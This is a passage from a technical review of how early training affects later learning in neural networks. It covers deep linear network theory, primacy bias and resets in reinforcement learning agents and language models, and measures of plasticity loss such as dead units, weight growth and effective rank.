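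*From Lazy to Rich* repeats this result from earlier work by Lukas Braun and colleagues. In their simulations, rounding errors pushed the network past zero, but only after an extreme slowdown. The paper also proves that the problem disappears when the two layers are unbalanced, because one weight is then still nonzero when the other changes sign.

The length of the delay depends on how unbalanced the layers are. A network trained with very small steps keeps the imbalance it started with, because the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant. If that difference is 0.01, going from 10 to −9.9 takes about 1.0 units of time, by the same kind of calculation as above. Each tenfold reduction in the difference adds only 0.23 units. Reversal is therefore slower than first learning, but it is practically impossible only when the layers are almost perfectly balanced.

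By contrast, psychologists have found that animals trained on a task well past mastery adapt faster when the experimenter reverses it. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) suggests that if only the final layer has to change, the features learned on the original task still suit the reversed one and make it easier to learn than random features would. In the two-layer example, freezing the first weight and retraining only the second takes $s$ from 10 to −9.9 in a time of 0.53, faster than first learning. Whether earlier training helps or hinders a reversal therefore depends on which layers adapt.

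### Two pathways that share one output

The calculations so far treat a mode as having only one place in the network. In the two-pathway network that Kleinman and colleagues studied, it has two. If $K_a$ and $K_b$ are the strengths of a mode in pathways $a$ and $b$, and both have $D$ balanced layers, then

$$\frac{dK_a}{dt} = D\, K_a^{\,2 - 2/D}\,(S - K_a - K_b)$$

and likewise for $K_b$. Both pathways respond to the same remaining error. Once $K_a + K_b = S$, the error is zero and both stop changing, whatever the split between them.

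That is why an early block of pathway $b$ left every mode in pathway $a$, while a late one left the modes equally divided. The pathways had four layers and trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01. During a block, the weights in $b$ were frozen, but its output still counted towards the total. Kleinman and colleagues also tried a block in the middle of training, from epoch 400. By then the network had learned the stronger modes, and they stayed equally divided between the pathways. Only the four weakest modes, which it had not yet learned, ended up in pathway $a$ alone. The final outputs were again the same.

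The learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the result. A further experiment showed that the blocked pathway could still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway $b$ for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed the second mode from pathway $a$. When the block ended, pathway $b$ learned only that mode, because the other modes no longer produced any error for it to learn from. They based this on an experiment by the neuroscientist R. W. Guillery, who damaged a small region of an animal's open eye while the other eye was closed. The eye that had been closed then took over only the part of the visual field affected by the damage.

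The late block has no effect in the model because removing the error signal only freezes weights that have already stopped moving. Blurred pictures, by contrast, create new errors whenever they appear, so the model doesn't explain why an already trained classifier resists late blur.

Depth again makes the effect stronger. With one layer, the exponent in the equation is zero, and both pathways grow equally fast whatever their current strength. With two layers, a pathway that is ahead keeps the same proportional lead. With three or more, its proportional lead grows, so a pathway that starts slightly ahead can end up dominating completely. In simulations with 2 to 13 layers, Kleinman and colleagues found that a block of 15 epochs shifted the division between the pathways further in deeper networks.

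All of this holds for small learning rates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that larger ones can undo the takeover without any change in the data. They explain this by *sharpness*, which measures how quickly the gradient changes in the direction of greatest curvature. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness there. At a higher rate, each step overshoots by more than the last.

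Kim and Lee proved that, for pathways with more than two layers, the sharpest solutions are those that put a mode entirely in one pathway. Dividing the mode equally between $H$ pathways of $D$ layers each multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/D - 1}$, which reduces it by about 29% for two pathways of four layers. At some learning rates, a network therefore can't settle on a solution where the mode is entirely in one pathway but can settle on one where it is divided equally.

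Within that range, training went through two stages. First, the stronger pathway took over, as it does with small steps. Then the network's error began to swing back and forth, and these swings moved strength from the dominant pathway to the other until the solution was flat enough to be stable. Kim and Lee saw the same pattern in a three-layer network with the nonlinear function tanh. Learning rates that are too high can flip the sign of the dominant pathway's contribution, and the rebalancing then fails.

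Kim and Lee gave one pathway a slightly larger starting strength but did not block any, so we can only infer that large steps would also reverse the effect of Kleinman and colleagues' early block. The inference seems safe, because stability depends on the weights' current values and not on how they reached them. It also fits Pawlak's finding that returning to a high learning rate removed most of the harm from early blur, though the mechanism in his classifiers may be different.

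### Filling in a partly observed matrix

Kleinman and colleagues tested whether early training can also change a network's answers, using *matrix completion*, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. One example is predicting how people would rate films they haven't seen from the ratings they have given. The task is only solvable if the table has a simple structure, usually a low *rank*, which is the number of modes it contains.

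Their tables had 100 rows and 100 columns, and the network was the product of $D$ weight matrices. They first trained it for a varying length of time on entries from a table of rank 10, then switched to entries from a table of rank 5 for 30,000 more epochs at a constant learning rate. They measured the average squared error over the whole table, including the entries not used in training.

With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries observed, a long first stage hurt the final result. If the switch came by about epoch 10,000, before the network had learned many of the ten modes, the network still found a low-rank solution and filled in the missing entries well. After a later switch, it kept more modes than it needed. With 4,000 entries observed, the length of the first stage made no difference, and the network ended with exactly five modes every time.

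Counting the numbers that can vary independently suggests why. A 100-by-100 table of rank 5 has 975 of them, and one of rank 10 has 1,900. A table with ten modes can therefore nearly fit almost any 2,000 entries, even if the true table has only five modes. It cannot do that for 4,000 entries, so the extra modes cause errors and training removes them. This rough argument predicts a change somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 entries, and one appeared in the experiments.

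Training first on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm, so a wrong starting point alone is not enough to cause it. Harm arose when the first task left the network with more modes than the second task needed, because extra modes give the network more ways to fit the observed entries while getting the others wrong.

Kleinman and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on a table of rank 6, then removed one mode of strength 20 from the table. With all the entries observed, the network dropped the mode, following the same formula as in the removal example above, and the first stage had no lasting effect. The result was nearly the same with half of the entries, but with only 1,500, the network did not reach a minimum-rank solution.

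The effect also occurred without corrupted or different data. In another test, the first stage used 1,000 correct entries and the second used those plus 500 more. A long first stage still raised the final error, much as training first on half the pictures did in Ash and Adams's classifiers.

Networks with one layer were unaffected by the first stage in all these comparisons because training changes a single matrix only at the observed entries, so they never learn anything about the missing ones. Trained directly on the rank-5 task, a one-layer network had an error of 0.795, compared with 0.053 for two layers and 0.0001 for three. Deeper networks were more sensitive to the first stage, but they also had much lower error when trained directly, so harm measured relative to that baseline can look large even if the absolute error is small.

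It is also debatable whether these experiments show a *critical period*. The first stage always began at epoch 0 and varied only in length, and no comparison placed the same amount of rank-10 training later. The results show that too much training on the wrong task can impair later learning, causing lasting harm to generalisation, but not that this harm depends on the training coming early.

### When later data leave several solutions open

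In both sets of experiments, early learning affected the final network when the later data were compatible with more than one solution. In the two-pathway model, every way of dividing a mode between the pathways produces the same outputs, so no amount of data can favour one. In matrix completion, many different tables fit 2,000 entries, and far fewer fit 4,000.

This is easiest to see in a linear model with one layer and more weights than examples. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, analysed such a model trained on a sequence of tasks. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit each new task perfectly. Gradient descent arrives at the one closest to where it started:

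$$\min_{w}\ \lVert w - w_{\text{old}}\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad X^{T}w = y$$

Here $X$ holds the new examples and $y$ the correct outputs. The weights move only as far as needed to fit the new examples, and any part of the old solution that those examples don't involve stays unchanged. If the inputs are random, fitting $n$ examples with $p$ weights preserves on average a fraction $r = 1 - n/p$ of the old solution's squared length. With 1,000 weights and 100 new examples, 90% of the squared length remains, even though the network fits the new examples perfectly.

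Early learning persists here without impairing later learning, since the network has no trouble fitting the new data. Early data has no advantage either, because in the formulas Lin and colleagues derived, every further task shrinks what remains of the previous ones by the same factor $r$. After ten tasks of that size, the last has about 2.6 times the weight of the first. Something has to counteract this fading for networks to be bound by what they learn *first*.

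One such mechanism occurs in deep linear networks, where a mode that gets ahead early grows faster and leaves less error for alternatives to learn from. This protects the early solution only if its lead goes unopposed until the error is gone, and only against alternatives that fit the data equally well. *From Lazy to Rich* reports that training on later tasks can overwrite what a deep linear network learned earlier, whatever the degree of imbalance between its layers.

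A broadly shared tendency has a large $S$, so the network would learn it early, and alternatives that would serve the same purpose may never develop. But if later training contradicts the tendency, the large $S$ would also produce a large error, and training would quickly remove it. If later training contradicts it in only a few situations, the network may keep the general rule and learn an exception, as the network in the salmon example did.

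### What linear models leave out

Saxe and colleagues also ran their 2013 task on a small nonlinear network using tanh, and its learning curves stayed close to the theoretical ones. They warned that the close match probably depends on the task. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so the theory can describe early training well but become inaccurate as the weights grow. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the two-pathway experiment with tanh and with ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. The results were similar, except that with ReLU a block in the middle of training also slightly affected modes the network had already partly learned.

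According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), training changes both the size and the direction of the weights in a ReLU network. The changes in size follow the same equations as a simple type of linear network, but the changes in direction, which determine which features a unit responds to, do not.

These models are of little use for explaining why some networks lose the ability to fit new data, because some kinds of failure can't occur in them. Unlike a ReLU unit, a linear unit can't become unresponsive to every input. The two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues analysed also has no poor local minima. It can learn slowly when its weights are near zero, but it will eventually fit its training data as well as its size allows.

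The equation for $s$ also omits weight decay, which would make a mode shrink exponentially when later data never involve it. The claim that such a mode stays at full strength therefore applies only to training without weight decay, and many real networks are trained with it.

For the question of broad tendencies, the basic theory's most important omission is any dependence between modes. In this theory, removing the animal–plant mode has no effect on how well the network tells birds from fish. The equations therefore can't show how much later skills protect the features they are built on.

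## Reinforcement learning agents that over-rely on early experience

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so poor early learning can also leave it with worse data to learn from later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced the term *primacy bias* for this kind of failure, borrowing it from psychology, where it describes people's habit of generalising from the first facts they meet and paying less attention to later ones. They define it in deep reinforcement learning as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process".

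### How early experience gets extra weight

Many agents record each step as a *transition*, which consists of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. They keep these transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random batches from it, so they can reuse each transition many times. The *replay ratio* is the number of training updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, which helps when steps are slow or expensive, as in robotics. Ratios of four or more are now common in top-performing agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025).

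The buffer starts almost empty, so the first updates all draw on a handful of transitions. Those transitions also stay available for longest. If the agent samples evenly and never deletes anything, then by step $T$ it has trained on a transition from step $t$ about

$$B R \,\ln(T/t)$$

times, where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ the replay ratio. In a run of a million steps, a transition from step 1,000 therefore gets about ten times as much use as one from step 500,000. A higher replay ratio leaves that proportion unchanged, but it means many more updates while the buffer is still small.

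The way these agents learn can make early errors worse. Most have a *critic*, a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward that will follow, with distant rewards counting for less. Training moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the action the agent would choose there. The target thus includes one of the critic's own estimates, possibly for an action the agent has never tried. If that estimate is wrong, the error feeds back into training.

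### Separating the data from the weights

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case, which they call heavy priming. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard agent that pairs a critic with an *actor*, the network that chooses actions, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The task came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on that data, then returned to normal training with one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more transitions.

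Their other test used a more realistic failure. With nine updates per step, SAC did poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which improved quickly and approached the best possible score. The failed agent's data was therefore good enough to learn from, but its weights had prevented it from doing so. The new agent also skipped training on a nearly empty buffer, which fits the idea that this early training caused the failure.

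Both tests are evidence of impaired later learning, but neither directly compares the harm from early and late overtraining, because the priming always came at the start. An experiment like Achille and colleagues' late-blur test could make that comparison by running the 100,000 updates on 100 transitions halfway through training.

### Resets

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *reset*, which re-initialises some or all of the network at regular intervals, then continues training with the same replay buffer. They reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, an agent that learns the control tasks from images, they reset the last three of seven layers. For SPR, which plays Atari video games, they reset only the last of five layers, because resetting the whole network noticeably harmed performance.

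Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent kept its buffer. When the researchers emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

They tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits the amount of play in each of 26 games. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player. Scores on the control tasks can reach 1,000. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of extreme ones.

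| Agent and benchmark | Measure | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | Interquartile mean | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SPR, Atari 100k | Mean | 0.578 | 0.911 |
| SAC, DeepMind Control | Interquartile mean | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, DeepMind Control | Interquartile mean | 569 | 762 |

The Atari mean makes the benefit of resets look larger than it is, because about half of the increase comes from one game, *Up N Down*, where the score rose from 8,873 to 60,185. Resets raised the score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in the other eight, including *Pong*.

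These figures also use the best replay ratio for each method. SAC's results at individual ratios (interquartile means again) show how much the problem depends on reusing data:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At SAC's default of one update per step, resets gave no benefit and may have lowered the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. *AltNet* (2025) reports a milder version of the same decline, in which SAC without resets improved as updates per step rose from 1 to 8 but did much worse at 32.

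Nikishin and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Resetting the weights to their original random values worked almost as well as drawing new ones, so the starting values were not the problem. Clearing only the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference. Weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), two standard forms of regularisation, both lowered SAC's scores.

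### Values that grow out of control

Much of this may not be overfitting. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming test on a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 transitions and trained agents on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The agents could still learn afterwards, but many took longer to start learning after longer priming.

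During priming, the critic's estimates grew far beyond any plausible value. Each reward in these tasks lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted rewards can't add up to more than 100. The estimates were too high even for transitions in the buffer, which are the ones an overfitted critic should get right.

Hussing and colleagues think the growth begins when the critic overestimates actions the agent has not tried. These overestimates then feed into the training targets, and the optimiser's running averages speed up the growth. When they forced the actor to stay close to recorded actions during priming, the values grew much less, though they still diverged somewhat.

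Their fix is a small change to the critic. Before the final layer, it divides the list of features by its length:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

The earlier layers can then no longer produce huge numbers, and only the final layer sets the scale of the values. With this change, the agent began learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates. In ordinary training, it did about as well with eight updates per step as standard SAC with resets did with 32.

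The two remedies differed more on a set of tasks with a simulated dog, where resets alone did no better than random behaviour while the modified critic did very well with just one update per step. Hussing and colleagues point out that a reset can help only if the agent has already collected some useful experience.

Runaway values explain only part of the problem, because resets still improved the modified agent at 32 updates per step. But in ordinary training at a high replay ratio, the values diverged at arbitrary times, not only at the start. Some of the problems that resets fix can therefore arise at any point in training, which weakens the link to *early* experience.

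Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-reliance on early data by adding random noise to what SAC observes. Noise should average out if the agent gives all its data equal weight, so it should do more harm to an agent that relies too much on its first samples. Resets helped on the two harder of three tasks, and their relative advantage grew with noise in the observations but not with noise in the actions. The loss of plasticity was also greatest early in training. But under the hardest conditions, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure, and Bordne and Biedenkapp say they did not verify the mechanism directly.

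### Resets since 2022

Resets soon became a way to train at higher replay ratios. *Symmetric Replay Training* (2023) credits Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues with using them to make additional updates useful. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) applies their method to choosing scientific experiments. It resets SAC's networks to an untrained state and keeps only the replay buffer.

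Other researchers soften the reset or avoid it. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a system for several cooperating agents that uses Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb method and runs at replay ratios of up to 50. It also reports that using a larger, strongly regularised critic works better than raising the replay ratio alone.

*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn first from stored data and then from live experience. At the switch, its method trains a newly initialised, partly frozen network to imitate the old one. This gives the agent new weights while roughly preserving its behaviour. The premise is that the behaviour is worth keeping and the problem is the state of the old weights.

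### What a successful reset proves

If an agent performs better after its weights are reset and its replay buffer is kept, then the old weights were holding back its performance, since the data were adequate. The early transitions were not harmful in themselves, because the reset agent trains on them again.

The result doesn't show what was wrong with the weights. The critic's values may have diverged, or many units may have stopped responding, which the next section covers. The agent may also have been stuck in a habit, but none of these experiments tested whether a specific early behaviour survived training that discouraged it. Such a test could reward one way of walking first and a different one later, then look for traces of the first.

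In one of Nikishin and colleagues' failed runs, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole, and earned a reward only when it succeeded. It reached the goal in roughly 2% of its attempts, but its critic never learned from those successes. This suggests that the run did not fail because the agent was stuck in a fixed habit.

### A language model overtrained on its first batch

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the priming test to a language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They trained a Llama model with about 3 billion weights on one small batch for 200 updates, then on the rest of the mathematical data as usual. At the end of training, it still did worse at mathematics than a model trained normally throughout.

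The later training may have been too short to show whether the model could recover. The paper's usual setup is one pass through 8,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 60 updates, with a learning rate that falls during training. If the priming test used this setup, the model had less than a third as many updates to recover as it had spent on the first batch. Hussing and colleagues found that agents that had looked permanently damaged did recover, but slowly, and the same may be true of this model.

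Liu and colleagues then built a training method called LoRR, which trains on each batch several times and includes a partial reset each time:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

Here $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the weights at the start of post-training. This reset pulls the weights back towards those of a pretrained model, rather than towards random values as in SAC. It applies only to selected parts of the network, because applying it to all layers gave worse results.

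LoRR raised the Llama model's average on six mathematics tests to 28.4%, compared with 26.1% for ordinary DPO. The gain does not come from the reset alone, because LoRR also mixes in the original data and adds an ordinary imitation loss. Turning off only the reset ($\alpha = 1$) lowered the scores on two of the tests by 1.3 and 1.8 percentage points.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model achieved much of the same effect. It reached 27.5% on Llama and 39.6% on a Qwen model of similar size, where LoRR reached 39.9%. However, the paper's main results give only 37.95% for what appears to be the same LoRR setup. The two LoRR figures differ mainly on two small competition tests, where a few problems can move the score by several points. LoRR also raised the average score of a 14-billion-weight model from 48.0% to 60.5% but lowered that of an 8-billion-weight model from 43.5%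 to 41.1%.

### Pretraining as the early experience

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "primacy bias" much more broadly, to mean a model's over-reliance on anything it learned in pretraining. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks each answer, for example to a math problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

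They measure *coverage*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its Pass@128). Coverage therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

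Their controlled experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They pretrained a classifier on labelled pictures in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common digit was proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. At $\beta = 1.2$, the most common digit makes up about 40% of the data and the rarest less than 3%. They then trained the classifier with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct classification, on data weighted towards the common digits, weighted towards the rare ones or divided equally among all ten.

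When training started from the pretrained network, coverage shrank if the training data favoured the common digits or was balanced. If the data favoured the rare digits, coverage rose at first and then fell because the network forgot the common ones. Coverage did not shrink in networks that started from random weights. A more skewed pretraining set also delayed learning of the rare digits and left more of the weights unchanged.

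The experiment shows that pretraining affects later learning, but varying the skew changes how often each digit appears in pretraining, not how early it appears. The pretrained network also seldom guesses the rare digits, so it rarely earns a reward for them. That alone would slow learning, even if its weights were as easy to change as randomly initialized ones.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a language model

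Nguyen and colleagues argue that RLVR keeps language models in the lazy regime. They compared published models with a linear approximation around the weights $\theta_0$ from which fine-tuning began:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gap between the predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical), was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, it was 12.7 and 17.9. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

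This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had moved those models only a short way, but weak evidence that pretraining had made them rigid. One supervised model and one reinforcement-learning model, both trained from the same pretrained network, Qwen3-8B-Base, had divergences of 17.9 and 0.04. Since the same starting weights moved a long way under supervised training, the difference must come from the methods, the data or the length of training.

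Nguyen and colleagues next trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty, leaving out those that it still could not solve after an initial round of reinforcement learning. Training on the harder problems barely raised the model's success rate on them, but it preserved or slightly extended coverage on other tests. These are the Pass@128 scores after 512 training steps:

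| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains over the original model are small, and the researchers did not repeat the runs. On MATH-500, the gain is one problem out of 500. A Llama model gave a weaker result. Training on hard problems did better than training on all problems, but it still lowered coverage from 61.0% to 57.8% on OlympiadBench and from 91.3% to 89.1% on MATH-500.

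With 2,048 steps of training on the hard problems, the Qwen model's overall coverage fell, but its coverage of problems that the original model had never solved rose steadily. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones, and the linear approximation began to break down. The lazy regime was therefore a stage that longer training could end.

Slow learning on hard problems may also come from the training method, GRPO, which samples 16 answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, the question provides no signal. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups. The paper's measurements show smaller gradients on harder problems, as this explanation predicts.

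### One name for two problems

In both kinds of primacy bias, the learner produces its own training data, so its current abilities limit what it can learn from. They have little else in common. SAC's problem comes from training too often on a few transitions, and re-initialising the network while keeping the data improves the result. Pretraining uses a large and varied body of text, and it gives a language model the abilities it needs to earn rewards. A language model with random weights would almost never answer a mathematics problem correctly, so it would learn almost nothing from the reward.

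The studies also support different claims. Nikishin and colleagues found that early experience impaired later learning. Nguyen and colleagues report something similar for hard problems, but in their longer runs old abilities faded as new ones appeared, which is evidence against strong persistence. LoRR's reset pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights, which is a remedy if the bias comes from the first batches of post-training but would reinforce a bias that came from pretraining.

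## What changes inside networks that stop learning

Resets show that an agent's old weights can hold it back, but not what is wrong with them. To find out, researchers have compared internal measurements of networks after long training with those of fresh networks. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have recently moved from blaming early overfitting towards causes they can measure, such as inactive units, growing weights and redundant features.

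### Measuring plasticity

Researchers can detect a loss of plasticity by training a network on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks and checking whether it does worse on the later ones. If the tasks get harder, they can compare the network with a newly initialised one trained on the same material. They can also copy the network partway through training, train the copy briefly on an unrelated *probe* task, and then discard the copy.

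Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned the probe into a formula. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at step $t$, and $\theta_t^*$ the weights after a short burst of training on a probe task with loss $\ell$. Plasticity is then

$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right]$$

where $b$ is a fixed baseline, such as the loss from always predicting the average. The change in plasticity is $P(\theta_t) - P(\theta_0)$. The baseline cancels out, which leaves a comparison with the network's own starting weights.

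Their probe targets came from a second network with random weights. They multiplied its output by 100,000 and took the sine, so the target varied almost at random from one input to the next. A fresh network's predictions average about zero, which would have given it an unfair advantage, so they also shifted the targets to match the trained network's average prediction. Each probe lasted 2,000 steps.

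### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They built one sequence from 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures and then had to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They reset the output layer between tasks, so any decline in performance had to come from the layers below.

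The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and at some learning rates they did worse. In well-tuned networks, accuracy usually rose over the first tasks before it fell.

In a second test, a ResNet-18 learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. It beat a network trained from scratch on the same categories until it had about 40, then fell behind. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. The learning rate returned to 0.1 at the start of every stage, so a rate that keeps falling throughout training can't explain this gap, though it seems to explain some of the harm from early blur.

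The worst failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard method that keeps little old data. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the environment had not changed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. Most earlier experiments on such tasks had stopped at about 3 million steps.

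Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. The method gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new units don't affect the network's output at first. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of steps. In the CIFAR-100 test, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

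That was enough to remove the gap on CIFAR-100 and keep accuracy high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the 5,000th task, the network reached its best accuracy in about 10 epochs, compared with about 125 for a fully re-initialised network. So it had kept something useful from earlier tasks and could still learn.

### Inactive units

If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, its output is always zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so training can't change them. Such a unit is *dead*, and it revives only if its inputs shift in the right direction. In 2023, Ghada Sokar and colleagues introduced a broader measure, which counts a unit as *dormant* if its average activity is below a small fraction of its layer's average. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), they found that dormant units build up in reinforcement learning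 agents and that resetting them helps the agents keep learning.

Lyle and colleagues' 2023 experiments showed one way that units die. The Adam optimiser divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Once a network has memorised its training labels, its gradients are tiny, and so is that average. If the labels suddenly change, the gradients jump but the average catches up slowly, so the next steps are very large. In the experiments, a small network memorised random labels for MNIST digits, then had to memorise new ones. After repeated changes, most of its units died, and it failed at a task that a fresh network could solve. Making the average adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the divisor prevented the collapse.

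However, Lyle and colleagues also found that networks often lose plasticity even when they have no dead units. Their later paper, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes a problem that counting dead units does not reveal. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged. Gradients still flow through this "zombie" unit, but it no longer adds any nonlinearity, so a network with too many zombie units can represent only simpler functions.

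*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy across its runs, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Networks with fewer than about 8% dead units reached accuracies of 27–33%, and those with more than 25% reached 20% at best. Some networks failed because of the curvature of the loss rather than dead units.

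### Growing weights and shrinking steps

Weights tend to grow over long training, which can make each step less effective. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals that pass through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant $c$ then leaves the output unchanged. But at weights $c$ times as large, the gradient is $c$ times smaller, and a step has to be $c$ times larger to have the same effect. The *effective learning rate* is therefore

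$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \ \text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \ \text{ for Adam,}$$

because Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient. If the weights double, the effective rate falls to a quarter under gradient descent and to half under Adam, even though the learning rate itself stays the same.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* uses a warm-start experiment to separate the effect of weight size from that of update size. The researchers trained classifiers on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70, raising the learning rate again between the two stages. In some networks, they regularly scaled the weights back to their original size. Updates were similar in size with and without this rescaling, but features changed less in the second stage if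 the weights had been free to grow. The rescaled networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much data they had started with.

Weight size alone is a poor guide to plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites a finding that plasticity does not consistently rise or fall with the final size of the weights. One reason is that saturated units block the gradients that would make weights grow, so a badly damaged network can still have small weights.

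### Redundant features

The units in a layer can all be active and still compute nearly the same thing. Researchers measure this redundancy with the *effective rank*. They collect the layer's outputs for many examples in a matrix, find its singular values $\sigma_k$, and compute

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A matrix with a hundred equal singular values has an effective rank of 100, but if one value is far larger than the rest, the effective rank is close to 1. Dohare and colleagues suggest that each task leaves the network with a low-rank solution, which is a poor starting point for the next task.

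They tracked this measure alongside dead units and weight size in networks that learned 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Comparing several training methods shows how well each measure predicts the loss of plasticity. The entries describe each method relative to plain gradient descent or over the course of training:

| Method | Loss of plasticity | Weight size | Dead units | Effective rank |
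|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | Smaller | Stopped growing | Kept increasing | Kept falling |
| Shrink and perturb | Almost none | Stopped growing | Fewer | Lower |
| Continual backpropagation | None | Stopped growing | Almost none | Stayed high |
| Dropout | Larger | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Adam | Much larger | Similar | About 60% | Large early drop |

Networks trained with shrink and perturb lost almost no plasticity, even though their effective rank was lower than that of networks trained with plain gradient descent, so low rank alone can't cause the problem. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably changing any of the three measures. Dohare and colleagues conclude that there must be other causes.

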